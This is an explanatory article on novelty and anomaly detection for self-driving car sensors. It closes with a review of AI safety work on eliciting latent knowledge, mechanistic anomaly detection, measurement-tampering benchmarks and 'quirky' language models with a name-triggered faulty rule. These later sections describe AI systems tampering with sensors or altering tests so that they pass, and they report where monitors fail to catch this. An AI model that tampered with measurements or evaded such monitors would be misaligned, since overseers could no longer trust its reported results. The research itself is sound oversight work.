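A lidar beam that hits an object may not return to the sensor. Matt black surfaces absorb much of the light, clear glass lets most of it through, and still water at a shallow angle reflects much of it away from the sensor. Fog and spray can return light from places where there is no solid object.

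Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, thousands of times longer than those of lidar. Radar waves pass through fog well, but the picture they produce is coarse. A radar that can separate directions one degree apart can distinguish two objects 100 metres away by direction alone only if they are at least about 1.7 metres apart. Radar reflects strongly from metal but weakly from cardboard and foam. It also measures only an object's speed towards or away from the sensor, so a pedestrian crossing at a right angle has almost no measurable speed of their own.

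Radar waves can bounce off a guardrail and produce a "ghost", an apparent object where there is none. An unusual radar reading is therefore weak evidence of an unusual object. To identify ghosts, software can follow the reading over time and check whether it moves like a mirror image of a real vehicle.

### Unknown points in a lidar scan

Lidar networks assign classes to individual points, so methods based on confidence or features can be applied to points instead of pixels. Li and colleagues' review of 3D applications explains that this is harder than with images because scans are incomplete and vary in density, so even a familiar car looks different when it is far away or partly hidden. But a scan also provides the object's real shape and size.

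Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, released what they believe is the first public data set of road anomalies with detailed labels for 3D points. It has 72 driving sequences recorded with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. Two of the sequences contain no anomalies and are used for training. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the STU team placed some of the objects, such as a computer monitor, and recorded them while driving slowly in a controlled environment, but came across others, such as a bucket, during normal driving on public roads. This mixture makes STU more realistic than a test with only staged objects.

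The first results were poor. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that an ensemble of networks had an average precision (AP) of 6.9% on the validation sequences and found only 18% of the unknown objects. LIDO, a 2026 method that compares each point's features with those of the known classes, reached an AP of 27.5%. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) raised this to 35.7% by adding camera images. It takes 46 milliseconds to process each scan on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 1.4 metres in that time.

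ReinSeg has an AUROC of 0.972, but this figure can be misleading because a detector with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. In ReinSeg's validation data, an average scan has about 99,000 points, of which 45 belong to unknown objects. When set to detect 95% of those, ReinSeg also flags about 10,500 ordinary points per scan, so only one in 250 flagged points belongs to an unknown object. LIDO flags more than three times as many ordinary points. A car doesn't need to detect every point on an object, so it could use a stricter threshold with far fewer false alarms, but a distant object may have only a few points.

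Researchers also test lidar detectors on SemanticKITTI, an older set of labelled drives. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats the dataset's catch-all classes, "other-structure" and "other-object", as unknown. These classes contain ordinary street objects and structures that fit no other class, so good results on them are weaker evidence that a detector can find truly unexpected objects than good results on STU.

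### Detecting something solid without naming it

A car can often avoid an obstacle without identifying it. Label-free detection relies on geometry, so it needs no training examples of the object. The software estimates the road surface from the lidar points and measures how far every other point lies above it. It then joins neighbouring raised points into clusters and checks whether each cluster persists in later scans. A cluster that persists in the car's path counts as an obstacle, whether it is a sofa, a kangaroo or a fallen sign.

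Similarly, some camera methods learn only what road looks like and treat anything else on the road as an obstacle. Shoeb and colleagues, who review these methods, leave open whether they are more efficient than a segmentation network that detects unknown objects itself.

Detecting obstacles by geometry alone can cause false alarms and missed hazards. Exhaust on a cold day can look solid, as can a plastic bag that the car could safely hit. A pothole produces no raised points, and a plank with nails may be too flat to stand out. Label-free detection also doesn't predict how an obstacle will move. Uber's software in Tempe treated unidentified objects as static. Cautious software would allow for movement in any direction until it had tracked the object long enough to predict its path.

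### Cross-checks between sensors and over time

Data from one sensor can correct errors in data from another that works differently. A shadow may look like an obstacle in a camera image, but lidar data will show flat road there. A black tyre may return few lidar points and still stand out against pale concrete in a camera image. Conflicting sensor data is a reason for the car to be driven more cautiously, even if neither network gives a high novelty score.

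Repeated observations help too. Suppose one scan moves the odds that an obstacle is real from even to 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. Three independent scans with the same result would raise the odds to 343 to 27, or about 93%. But successive scans are rarely independent. If steam from a manhole causes one false reading, it will probably cause the next two as well, so the extra scans hardly change the probability.

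A network can combine sensors without checking them against each other. ReinSeg uses camera content relevant to each patch of ground to adjust the lidar features by at most 10% of their size. When Zhang, Wang and Zuo removed this limit, average precision (AP) fell to 18.4%. With the limit, the system still performed well when cameras were missing, with an AP of 34.5% after four of the eight images were removed.

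ReinSeg's AP fell only from 35.7% to 35.0% when its images came from a different part of the same drive, at least 25 metres away. This is reassuring for a car with a faulty camera, but it means that ReinSeg hardly responds when its cameras and lidar show different places, so a separate check would have to catch that fault. The test also suggests that much of the improvement over LIDO doesn't come from matching images to the scene. A version with the same added layers but no images reached 33.0%.

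Cross-checking sensors is hardest when they all agree and are wrong. On a road with black ice, the camera records dark asphalt, the lidar measures a flat surface, and the radar finds no obstacle, all of which are consistent with a safe road.

Safety calculations that ignore such shared causes can greatly underestimate how many hazards are missed. If three sensors each miss 1% of hazards independently, all three miss one hazard in a million. But if one hazard in a thousand is of a kind that none of them can detect, all three miss about one in a thousand, a thousand times as many. A thermometer or a measurement of wheel slip might help detect black ice where another camera would not.

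### A strange scene or a dirty lens?

Fog in the air or mud on the lens can blur a camera image. Software can often distinguish the two by how the disturbance behaves. The following patterns are typical but not conclusive.

| Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A patch stays at the same pixels while the car moves | Dirt or water on the lens |
| The same beam is missing from every lidar scan | A fault in the lidar |
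| Edges in the lidar scan and the camera image are offset in the same way everywhere | A sensor has moved out of alignment |
| All cameras lose contrast and the lidar's range falls | Fog or heavy rain |
| A patch moves through the image as the car approaches, and lidar points appear there | A real object |

Developers have long treated dirt on the lens as a separate detection task. *SoilingNet* (2019) argues that a highly automated car must detect a soiled lens and correct the problem itself, because no driver is there to wipe it. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) describes a detector that triggers a cleaning system for mud, water or foam left by detergent. It also adds generated images of dirty lenses to the training data, which improved detection. A dedicated detector works here because dirt is a foreseeable problem with a known remedy. A general novelty detector would only raise an alarm, without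 indicating that the lens needs washing.

Sensor faults can also disrupt the novelty detector. *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024) reports tests of leading detectors on camera images with sensor degradation, lens contamination, bad weather and motion blur. Every detector had weaknesses. Even changing single pixels, as happens when an image sensor ages, sometimes altered performance noticeably. A dead pixel is irrelevant to driving, so a car should correct known sensor defects before it computes a novelty score.

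In April 2026, researchers presented a broader comparison of nine widely used detectors, tested on simulated and real driving images. The detectors used four approaches: distance, density, reconstruction and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images. The researchers created unfamiliar inputs with three kinds of weather change and four kinds of adversarial attack, which are small alterations designed to mislead a network. Distance-based detectors were the most accurate and consistent, closely followed by density-based ones. Reconstruction and GAN-based detectors varied more from test to test.

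This result favours distance-based methods for detecting changed conditions. The tests changed the appearance of whole images, for example with artificial fog, so they don't show whether these methods would find a new object on the road, such as a ladder.

Detection is much easier where engineers control the conditions. PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour method, compares small patches of each image with stored patches from flawless examples. It reached an AUROC of 0.996 on MVTec AD, a standard industrial inspection test covering 15 kinds of product and material. The camera and lighting hardly change between these images, so almost any difference from the stored patches is a defect.

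*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, includes 503 microscope slides of stained tissue in ten groups, which differ in the type of tumour and sometimes in the scanner. If a hospital buys a new scanner, a detector may score every slide as unfamiliar, even if it was trained on that kind of tissue. Unlike a car observing a pedestrian in fog, the laboratory can check for this by scanning the same slide on both machines and comparing the scores.

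## Can a detector trained only on familiar data recognise the unfamiliar?

Most of the detectors described so far score inputs with a network trained only to sort familiar inputs into classes. Li and colleagues argue that this approach is wrong in principle and that a better formula or a larger network will not fix it. If they are right, some unfamiliar objects will always pass as familiar unless engineers accept a great many false alarms.

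### The argument

Training a classifier reduces its loss on separating its own classes, which does little to make the network learn features that don't help with that task. A network trained only to distinguish cars from trucks may rely on height and outline without learning to represent fur.

Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples, and logit-based scores measure how uncertain the network is about the input's label. Neither gives the probability that the input came from a different source than the training data, which is what an engineer wants to know.

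Detectors work because unfamiliar inputs often produce unusual features or uncertain labels. But if a model has never seen a dog, and the dog shares the few features the model uses to recognise trucks, its features will look ordinary and the model will confidently label it a truck. The model is also uncertain about a photograph that shows both a car and a truck, even though both are familiar. Li and colleagues conclude that detectors relying on features or label uncertainty make errors that no choice of score can remove.

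The step about training is the weakest. Networks usually learn more than their task requires, and detectors depend on this extra information. Only experiments can show how often it is enough to recognise unfamiliar data.

### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

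Three classes give a network very little to learn from, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Real detectors don't have these labels. The oracle still confused some familiar images with images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs of other classes. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as the lowest that any feature-based method could achieve with that network. This is an estimate of the limit, because a linear classifier draws a flat boundary and a curved one might do better.

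Real detectors fell well short of the oracle. Much of the gap came from features irrelevant to telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. When the group used both kinds of image to pick the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 best directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so an engineer can't know which directions to keep without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images will appear.

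### Confident mistakes and honest doubt

The logit-based scores had an average FPR@95 of over 60% across 14 networks and three unfamiliar data sets. For softmax confidence it was 66.5%, meaning that about two in three unfamiliar images passed as familiar when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Pictures of striped textures were among the worst cases. The networks were as confident about them as about familiar photographs, and every logit-based score did about as well as guessing.

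Detectors also mistook familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the listed classes, so more than one label is correct and low confidence is appropriate. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. A street scene with overlapping cars, cyclists and pedestrians might cause the same kind of false alarm.

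One of their examples is less convincing. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted as familiar about 95% of the sentence pairs in a second collection, made up of image captions. But both collections use the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, where the inputs change but the task does not, and a user may want the model to accept the captions.

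Li and colleagues also point out that developers deliberately train networks to give the same answer when an image is blurred or noisy. The better this training works, the less one can tell from the network's output that the image was blurred. If a car needs both a steady label for a pedestrian in fog and a warning about the fog, the warning should probably come from a source other than that output.

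### Do the usual remedies help?

Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about sample outliers, improved detection on most of the new classes that Li and colleagues tested. But it also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on images of CIFAR-10 classes whose appearance had changed, either through noise, snow or fog or because the photographs came from another collection. In the experiment by Hein and colleagues, training with noise images as outliers left accuracy on familiar images unchanged, so the loss of accuracy depends on which outliers developers use.

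Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar weakness. The group trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Bayesian methods and ensembles are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. In a simple statistical estimate, a hundred times as many examples cut the standard error to a tenth. With unlimited familiar data, no uncertainty about a Bayesian model's weights would remain, so its epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input, even unfamiliar ones. The group tested this by training a Bayesian final layer on fixed features to recognise aeroplanes,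 dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary network.

The objection is sound where familiar data determine all the weights, but in a large network they may not. If a feature is zero in every familiar image, those images provide no information about its weight, however many there are. A Bayesian method therefore stays uncertain about an input in which that feature is large. The experiment trained only one layer, so fewer weights could be left undetermined than if it had trained a whole network.

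Researchers who work on uncertainty have responded to this criticism in different ways. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) accepts it and argues that OOD detection is the wrong test for a method that measures doubt about labels, but still reports OOD results. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) acknowledges the limitations of OOD detection but keeps it as a test, because it separates competing methods more clearly than a test of which predictions to withhold.

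### Why modelling the familiar data is not enough

A density model seems to avoid the whole problem, because it learns what familiar inputs look like instead of how to separate classes. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are

P(unfamiliar | x) / P(familiar | x) = (π / (1 − π)) × p_out(x) / p_in(x),

where π is the share of unfamiliar inputs and p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar ones. The model supplies only p_in. Ranking inputs by p_in alone is correct if p_out is the same everywhere, and can otherwise be wrong.

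Li and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs come from N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones come from N(2,1), the same curve moved two units to the right. A perfect model of the familiar data gives higher novelty scores to numbers further from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.855. A very poor model, centred far to the left, gives higher scores to larger numbers, and its AUROC is 0.921, the highest that any score can reach here.

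The poor model detects better only because the unfamiliar numbers happen to lie on the right. If they came from N(−2,1) instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the accurate model's would still be 0.855. The accurate model is therefore the better choice when the direction is unknown. Still, the example proves that a better fit to familiar data doesn't guarantee better detection.

Density also depends on how the data is represented. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, all values have the same density, so none gets a higher novelty score. If software stores x² instead, values near 1 have the lowest density and so the highest novelty score, even though the inputs are the same.

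In images, which consist of many thousands of numbers, the point with the highest probability density may be one that almost never occurs. For example, if 100 independent numbers are each drawn from N(0,1), the density is highest where all of them are zero, at about 5 × 10²¹ times the density at distance 10 from that point. Yet almost every sample lies between 8.5 and 11.5 from the centre, in a shell called the typical set, because there is far more volume at that distance. This is one way an unfamiliar input can have a higher density than familiar ones, a result that Nalisnick and colleagues, among others, observed in real generative models.

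In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues proposed testing for typicality, flagging inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. The all-zero point would then count as strange. Li and colleagues reply that this depends on which property one measures. The all-zero point's distance from the centre is highly untypical, but the average of its 100 numbers is 0, which is typical. They also describe a model that has learned 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so the model would score every dog as far more novel than every cat. Somebody therefore has to decide which differences matter, because the familiar data don't determine this.

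Their experiments fit this account. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet often accurately rebuilt noisy pictures of textures it had never trained on, so it detected them very poorly. It detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well. In another test, the group gradually replaced the measured covariances in the bell-curve model behind Mahalanobis distance with a crude standard one. As the fit to familiar data got worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar effect in most of its tests on text and documents, with AUROC gains of up to 0.08.

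### When detection is possible in theory

Theorists ask whether any learning procedure could succeed, whatever network it used. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, defines detection as learnable if some procedure gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error as the number of familiar examples grows. The same procedure must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

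This is impossible if all pairs are allowed, as the bell curves show. Suppose half of all inputs are unfamiliar. If these follow N(2,1), the best rule accepts numbers below 1 and is wrong 16% of the time. If they follow N(−2,1), that rule is wrong 58% of the time, and the best rule instead accepts numbers above −1. The training data are the same in both cases, so the procedure has no basis for choosing between the two rules. A compromise that accepts numbers between about −1.35 and 1.35 is wrong 22% of the time in either case, and additional familiar data will not reduce that to 16%.

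When the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, even the best rule makes mistakes. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable even without overlap if the available rules can accept infinitely many inputs and have limited complexity, as is generally true of the rules that a neural network of fixed size can represent. They conjectured that detection would be learnable if the rules were simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and always included one that makes no mistakes.

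Garov and Chaudhuri disproved the conjecture in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). Their counterexample uses a set of rules, each of which accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. No finite sample of familiar examples can identify the excluded number, because infinitely many candidates always remain. They also showed that separation alone isn't enough once the limit on complexity is removed. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, no procedure can keep its expected error below 25% for every separated pair.

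Further assumptions change the answer. The middle column of this table covers the weaker kind of success, in which some amount of data is always enough but nobody can say beforehand how much.

| What the engineer may assume | Does enough data suffice? | Can one fix the amount in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of known maximum size |
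| They never coincide, and the density of one of them changes only gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| They never coincide, and familiar inputs occupy a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the row above, and familiar inputs also have a density, so none of their probability sits on the region's edge | Yes | No |

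If the width of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, a detector can accept only inputs that lie closer than that width to a training example. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill the familiar region.

Filling the region can take a huge amount of data. If the gap is about a tenth of the region's width, ten features give 10 billion cells of that size to fill, and a small image network has 512 features. Real features occupy far less of the space than this suggests, because many of them vary together. The more serious problem is that nobody can check the gap for objects nobody has seen. Objects that differ in the world may not differ in their features. The three-class network gave cats and dogs overlapping features, even though they look plainly different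 in photographs.

Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri interpret the theory more optimistically and suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data have properties that make detection easier.

### Does broad pretraining solve it?

A network trained on images of most of the visual world should have learned features that distinguish most things, even if its current task doesn't need those features. Li and colleagues accept that such broad training helps. On photographs of textures, the FPR@95 of softmax confidence fell from 66% with ResNet-50, a standard network, to 48% with the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from internet-scale data without labels. But on ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle for that DINOv2 network had an AUROC below 0.95, and the best real detector did worse.

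Some of the benefit of pretraining also comes from networks having already seen the classes that the test treats as unfamiliar. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images rose sharply for networks whose pretraining had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection those images come from. This would still help a car, since it doesn't matter why its software can recognise a kangaroo. But it is little evidence of how well such networks would detect hazards that are missing from the internet as well.

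Pretraining matters most for systems that work with one kind of image, such as X-rays or satellite pictures. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) found in *Domain Feature Collapse* that networks trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits as familiar. Every training image was medical, so information that distinguished medical images from others never helped to choose a label. They prove that a network which keeps only the information it needs for its labels will discard information that identifies the domain. Real networks don't compress their inputs that completely, but the result with digits suggests that they can lose enough of this information to miss unfamiliar images.

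Pretrained features that the group left unchanged had nearly the opposite weakness. A nearest-neighbour detector using them accepted as familiar only 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of images of new classes within the same domain. After ordinary training on the single domain, a pretrained ResNet accepted 38.9% of images from other domains and 61.8% of images of new classes. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for the first pattern. A detector that learns without labels must fail when the information it needs for its own training task is independent of the labels.

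Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore use both kinds of feature. Pretrained features first reject images from another domain, and the specialised network then looks for new classes among the rest. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), they avoid running a second network by training the specialised one to reproduce the part of DINOv2's features unrelated to its classes. This lowered the nearest-neighbour score's FPR@95 for other domains by about 13 percentage points, averaged over eight data sets, without reducing accuracy on the main task.

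The unfamiliar things a car meets are mostly new objects in otherwise normal streets, such as a kangaroo on a suburban road. These are more like new classes within a familiar domain than images from another domain, and pretrained features on their own were poor at detecting such classes.

### Are real inputs kinder than the theorems?

The impossibility proofs assume that unfamiliar data could lie anywhere. Real objects are more constrained, and Balachandran, an independent researcher, offers some evidence on how much this helps. He compared detectors with a supervised oracle across 19 settings involving images, text and documents, and presents the gap between them as another instance of the one that Li and colleagues describe. The gap in AUROC was 0.001 for a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most inputs similar to the training data. The largest gap was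 0.29, for posts about Macintosh hardware, where the oracle scored 0.88 and the three main detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

These gaps are only a rough guide, because the oracle used measurements of how the network reacts to disturbances, while some of the detectors used the network's ordinary features. Balachandran also withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows as unfamiliar inputs get closer to familiar ones, after finding that his measure of closeness was itself a detection score.

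His paper also warns that a bad test result can come from a mistake in the benchmark. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The network had trained on memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar. After he removed them from the training data, the same detector scored 0.911. He found no such mistake in 24 standard pairs of image data sets, so it can't explain the results of Li and colleagues, but a very low score on a home-made benchmark is a reason to check whether the test classes also appear in the training data.

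The small gaps are encouraging for novelty similar to what researchers have tested, but they don't measure how often a car will meet the equivalent of the Macintosh posts. Li and colleagues cite driving as a case where unfamiliar inputs differ each time, which makes it hard to choose representative examples.

### Predicting errors instead of novelty

A monitor may not need to recognise novelty if its job is to reject the inputs that the network gets wrong, as Guérin and colleagues propose. By that standard, some of the supposed failures of novelty detectors are not failures. For example, it is reasonable to reject an ambiguous familiar photograph, because the network's label may well be wrong. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes networks trained on partly wrong labels, whose low-confidence mistakes on familiar images get scores much like those of unfamiliar images. This similarity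 undermines a novelty detector but matters little for a monitor that should reject both.

When a network meets a new kind of object, every label it can give is wrong, so predicting the error still means recognising that the object is new. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks, so no monitor that relied on its confidence could have caught those errors.

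A test on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain, suggests checking both whether a recording is unfamiliar and how confident the classifier is. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), one monitor rejected unfamiliar recordings. Another used the classifier's confidence to estimate its chance of being right and rejected anything below 60%.

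| Monitor | Familiar recordings: kept | Accuracy on those kept | Mixed recordings: kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |

The confidence monitor predicted errors better than the novelty monitor on familiar recordings. When unfamiliar recordings were mixed in, the confidence monitor kept nearly everything and accuracy fell sharply, probably because only familiar recordings had been used to estimate how likely a prediction was to be right at each confidence level. The novelty monitor held accuracy steady by discarding half the data. Using both monitors together gave the highest accuracy in both conditions.

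## Can a model's internal activations show that its sensors are misleading?

A sensor reading can look ordinary and still be false. If a camera's picture freezes as a car pulls away from a junction, each frame is a familiar image of an empty road, so a detector that checks single images has nothing unusual to detect. But if a network also receives the car's speed, its activations (the numbers its neurons compute from an input) might reflect the conflict between the still picture and that speed, even if its output does not. AI safety researchers have studied whether software can extract such information from activations, mostly in language models, with mixed results.

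### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of an imaginary vault, where an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, receives camera images and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would still show a diamond in its place.

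To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so its activations should contain information about the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report such information. The obvious method is to add a second output, a "reporter", that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

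Two different reporters could do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which never happens in the training cases. If people sometimes mislabel the simple cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

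Christiano and colleagues accept that more cameras would help, but they don't want to rely on them because a capable system might find plans that fool every camera. A car's software doesn't normally search for such plans. Faults, dirt and weather mislead its sensors instead, and these causes don't adapt when engineers add a camera.

Many sensor systems have less evidence that a sensor is misleading than the vault's predictor has. The predictor receives the planned actions, so its input contains evidence of the theft. A network computes its activations from its input, so they can't reveal carbon monoxide poisoning if that input is only a normal pulse-oximeter reading. Activations can expose a misleading sensor only if something else in the input indicates the problem, such as another sensor, an earlier frame or the system's own commands.

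### The usual answer for an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method that needs no reporter. In trusted recordings, the camera shows a diamond because light reflects from a real diamond that stays where it is. When the predictor predicts the same picture in a new case, software would check whether the prediction arose in the same way. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the usual explanation no longer applies.

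Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether a model processed an input in an unusual way, whereas an ordinary novelty detector tests whether the input itself is unusual. The results can differ because a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines mechanistic anomalies as inputs on which the model's behaviour seems reasonable but comes from anomalous internal mechanisms.

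The Alignment Research Center wants to find a formal explanation of the model's usual predictions and test whether that explanation covers a new case. When it proposed the method, the Center had no adequate definition of such an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding an explanation for a real model would be impossible. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, it also considers the possibility that no practical method could tell some pairs of mechanisms apart.

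Most experiments use a simpler substitute:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which people know that the model reached its answers in the normal way.
2. Run the model on these cases and record its activations at one or more layers.
3. Describe their normal pattern, for example by their average and covariance.
4. Record the activations for each new input, and raise an alarm if they lie too far from that pattern.

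Checking a model's activations against an average and a covariance is the same Mahalanobis calculation that novelty detectors use, so it can also raise alarms at strange but harmless inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a related limitation, which is that current tools can find which features are active in a network but not which mechanisms are, because the network's parameters implement the mechanisms.

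Even a perfect mechanistic detector would miss errors that a network makes through its usual process. For example, when Li and colleagues' network labelled dogs as trucks, it may have used the same features it uses for real trucks.

### Tests with false measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where several measurements indicate a good outcome that didn't happen. For example, an AI system that writes software might alter the tests so that they pass. The paper introduces four datasets of text and code. The language model GPT-4 supplied the "true" answers for the stories and edited texts in these datasets.

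| Collection | Question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | Did an AI system reach its profit target? | An auditor's findings from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Three techniques beat the baselines |
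| Edited texts | Did the original text meet a condition? | Three properties that an edit should have added if it did | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Functions | Is a piece of code correct? | Several test cases | No technique beat the baselines |

For each collection, the group trained a language model to predict the measurements. The measurements always matched the truth in the trusted examples but were sometimes false in the others, and the detector had no labels showing when they were false. It had to distinguish cases where all the measurements were correctly positive from cases where all were falsely positive.

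One technique uses examples of tampering that only partly succeeded. If the vault's contents have the right shine but the wrong hardness, something has probably gone wrong. The group trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on activations, to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. If complete tampering leaves traces in the activations similar to those of partial tampering, the probe can detect complete tampering, which cross-checks between sensors can't.

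A second technique, the "dirtiness" probe, learns to separate trusted positive cases from all other positive ones, in the hope that false positives look stranger than real ones. A third technique removes from the activations the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted cases. The probe has to rely on other information, which might be the truth about the diamond.

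It is unclear how close these techniques came to the best achievable result. The group compared them with probes trained on the true answers, and wrote in the discussion that some techniques almost matched these probes on the vault programs and the stories. But according to the detailed results, none came close on the stories, and the paper's statements about the vault programs contradict each other.

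The failure on functions likely happened because the model predicted individual test results poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the vault measurements. A model that predicts a measurement poorly may not represent what caused it. Roger and colleagues also note that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the functions or the edited texts, and they don't know whether the techniques or the data are at fault. They didn't test a system that tries to avoid detection.

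### Two language models with a hidden rule

EleutherAI, a research group, tested anomaly detectors on "quirky" language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears with the question, but follows a faulty rule when the name is Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) introduced this type of test model. EleutherAI trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to behave this way, and used 16 names for each role because a detector could otherwise succeed just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice.

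The detectors learned the normal pattern from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to separate the two roles on harder questions with new names. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors, then the AUROC of the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
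| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Engineers can't know which detector is best until after the test, so the averages are a better guide to what they could expect. The detectors worked very well on arithmetic, but on the other tasks with Llama, the average detector did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse.

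Some of Llama's results do not test the detectors fairly. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, sentence implication or science questions, so there was little unusual behaviour to detect. On city populations, nearly all the correct answers changed from "true" on the easy questions to "false" on the hard ones, although the detectors still worked in Mistral despite this change. Sentiment is the clearest failure, because Llama did learn the faulty rule and the average detector still missed the unusual behaviour.

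EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

More elaborate methods brought no consistent improvement. One estimates how much the model's answer would change if each attention head, a component that moves information between words, had a typical activation instead of its actual one. This comes closer to examining why the model gave its answer. The method's best version averaged 0.850 on Mistral, against 0.846 for a similar detector using raw activations, but on Llama it scored 0.730 against 0.762. An earlier post, EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, also reported no consistent improvement. The team could detect adversarial images fairly easily with standard techniques, but didn't test attacks designed to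 fool both the model and the detectors.

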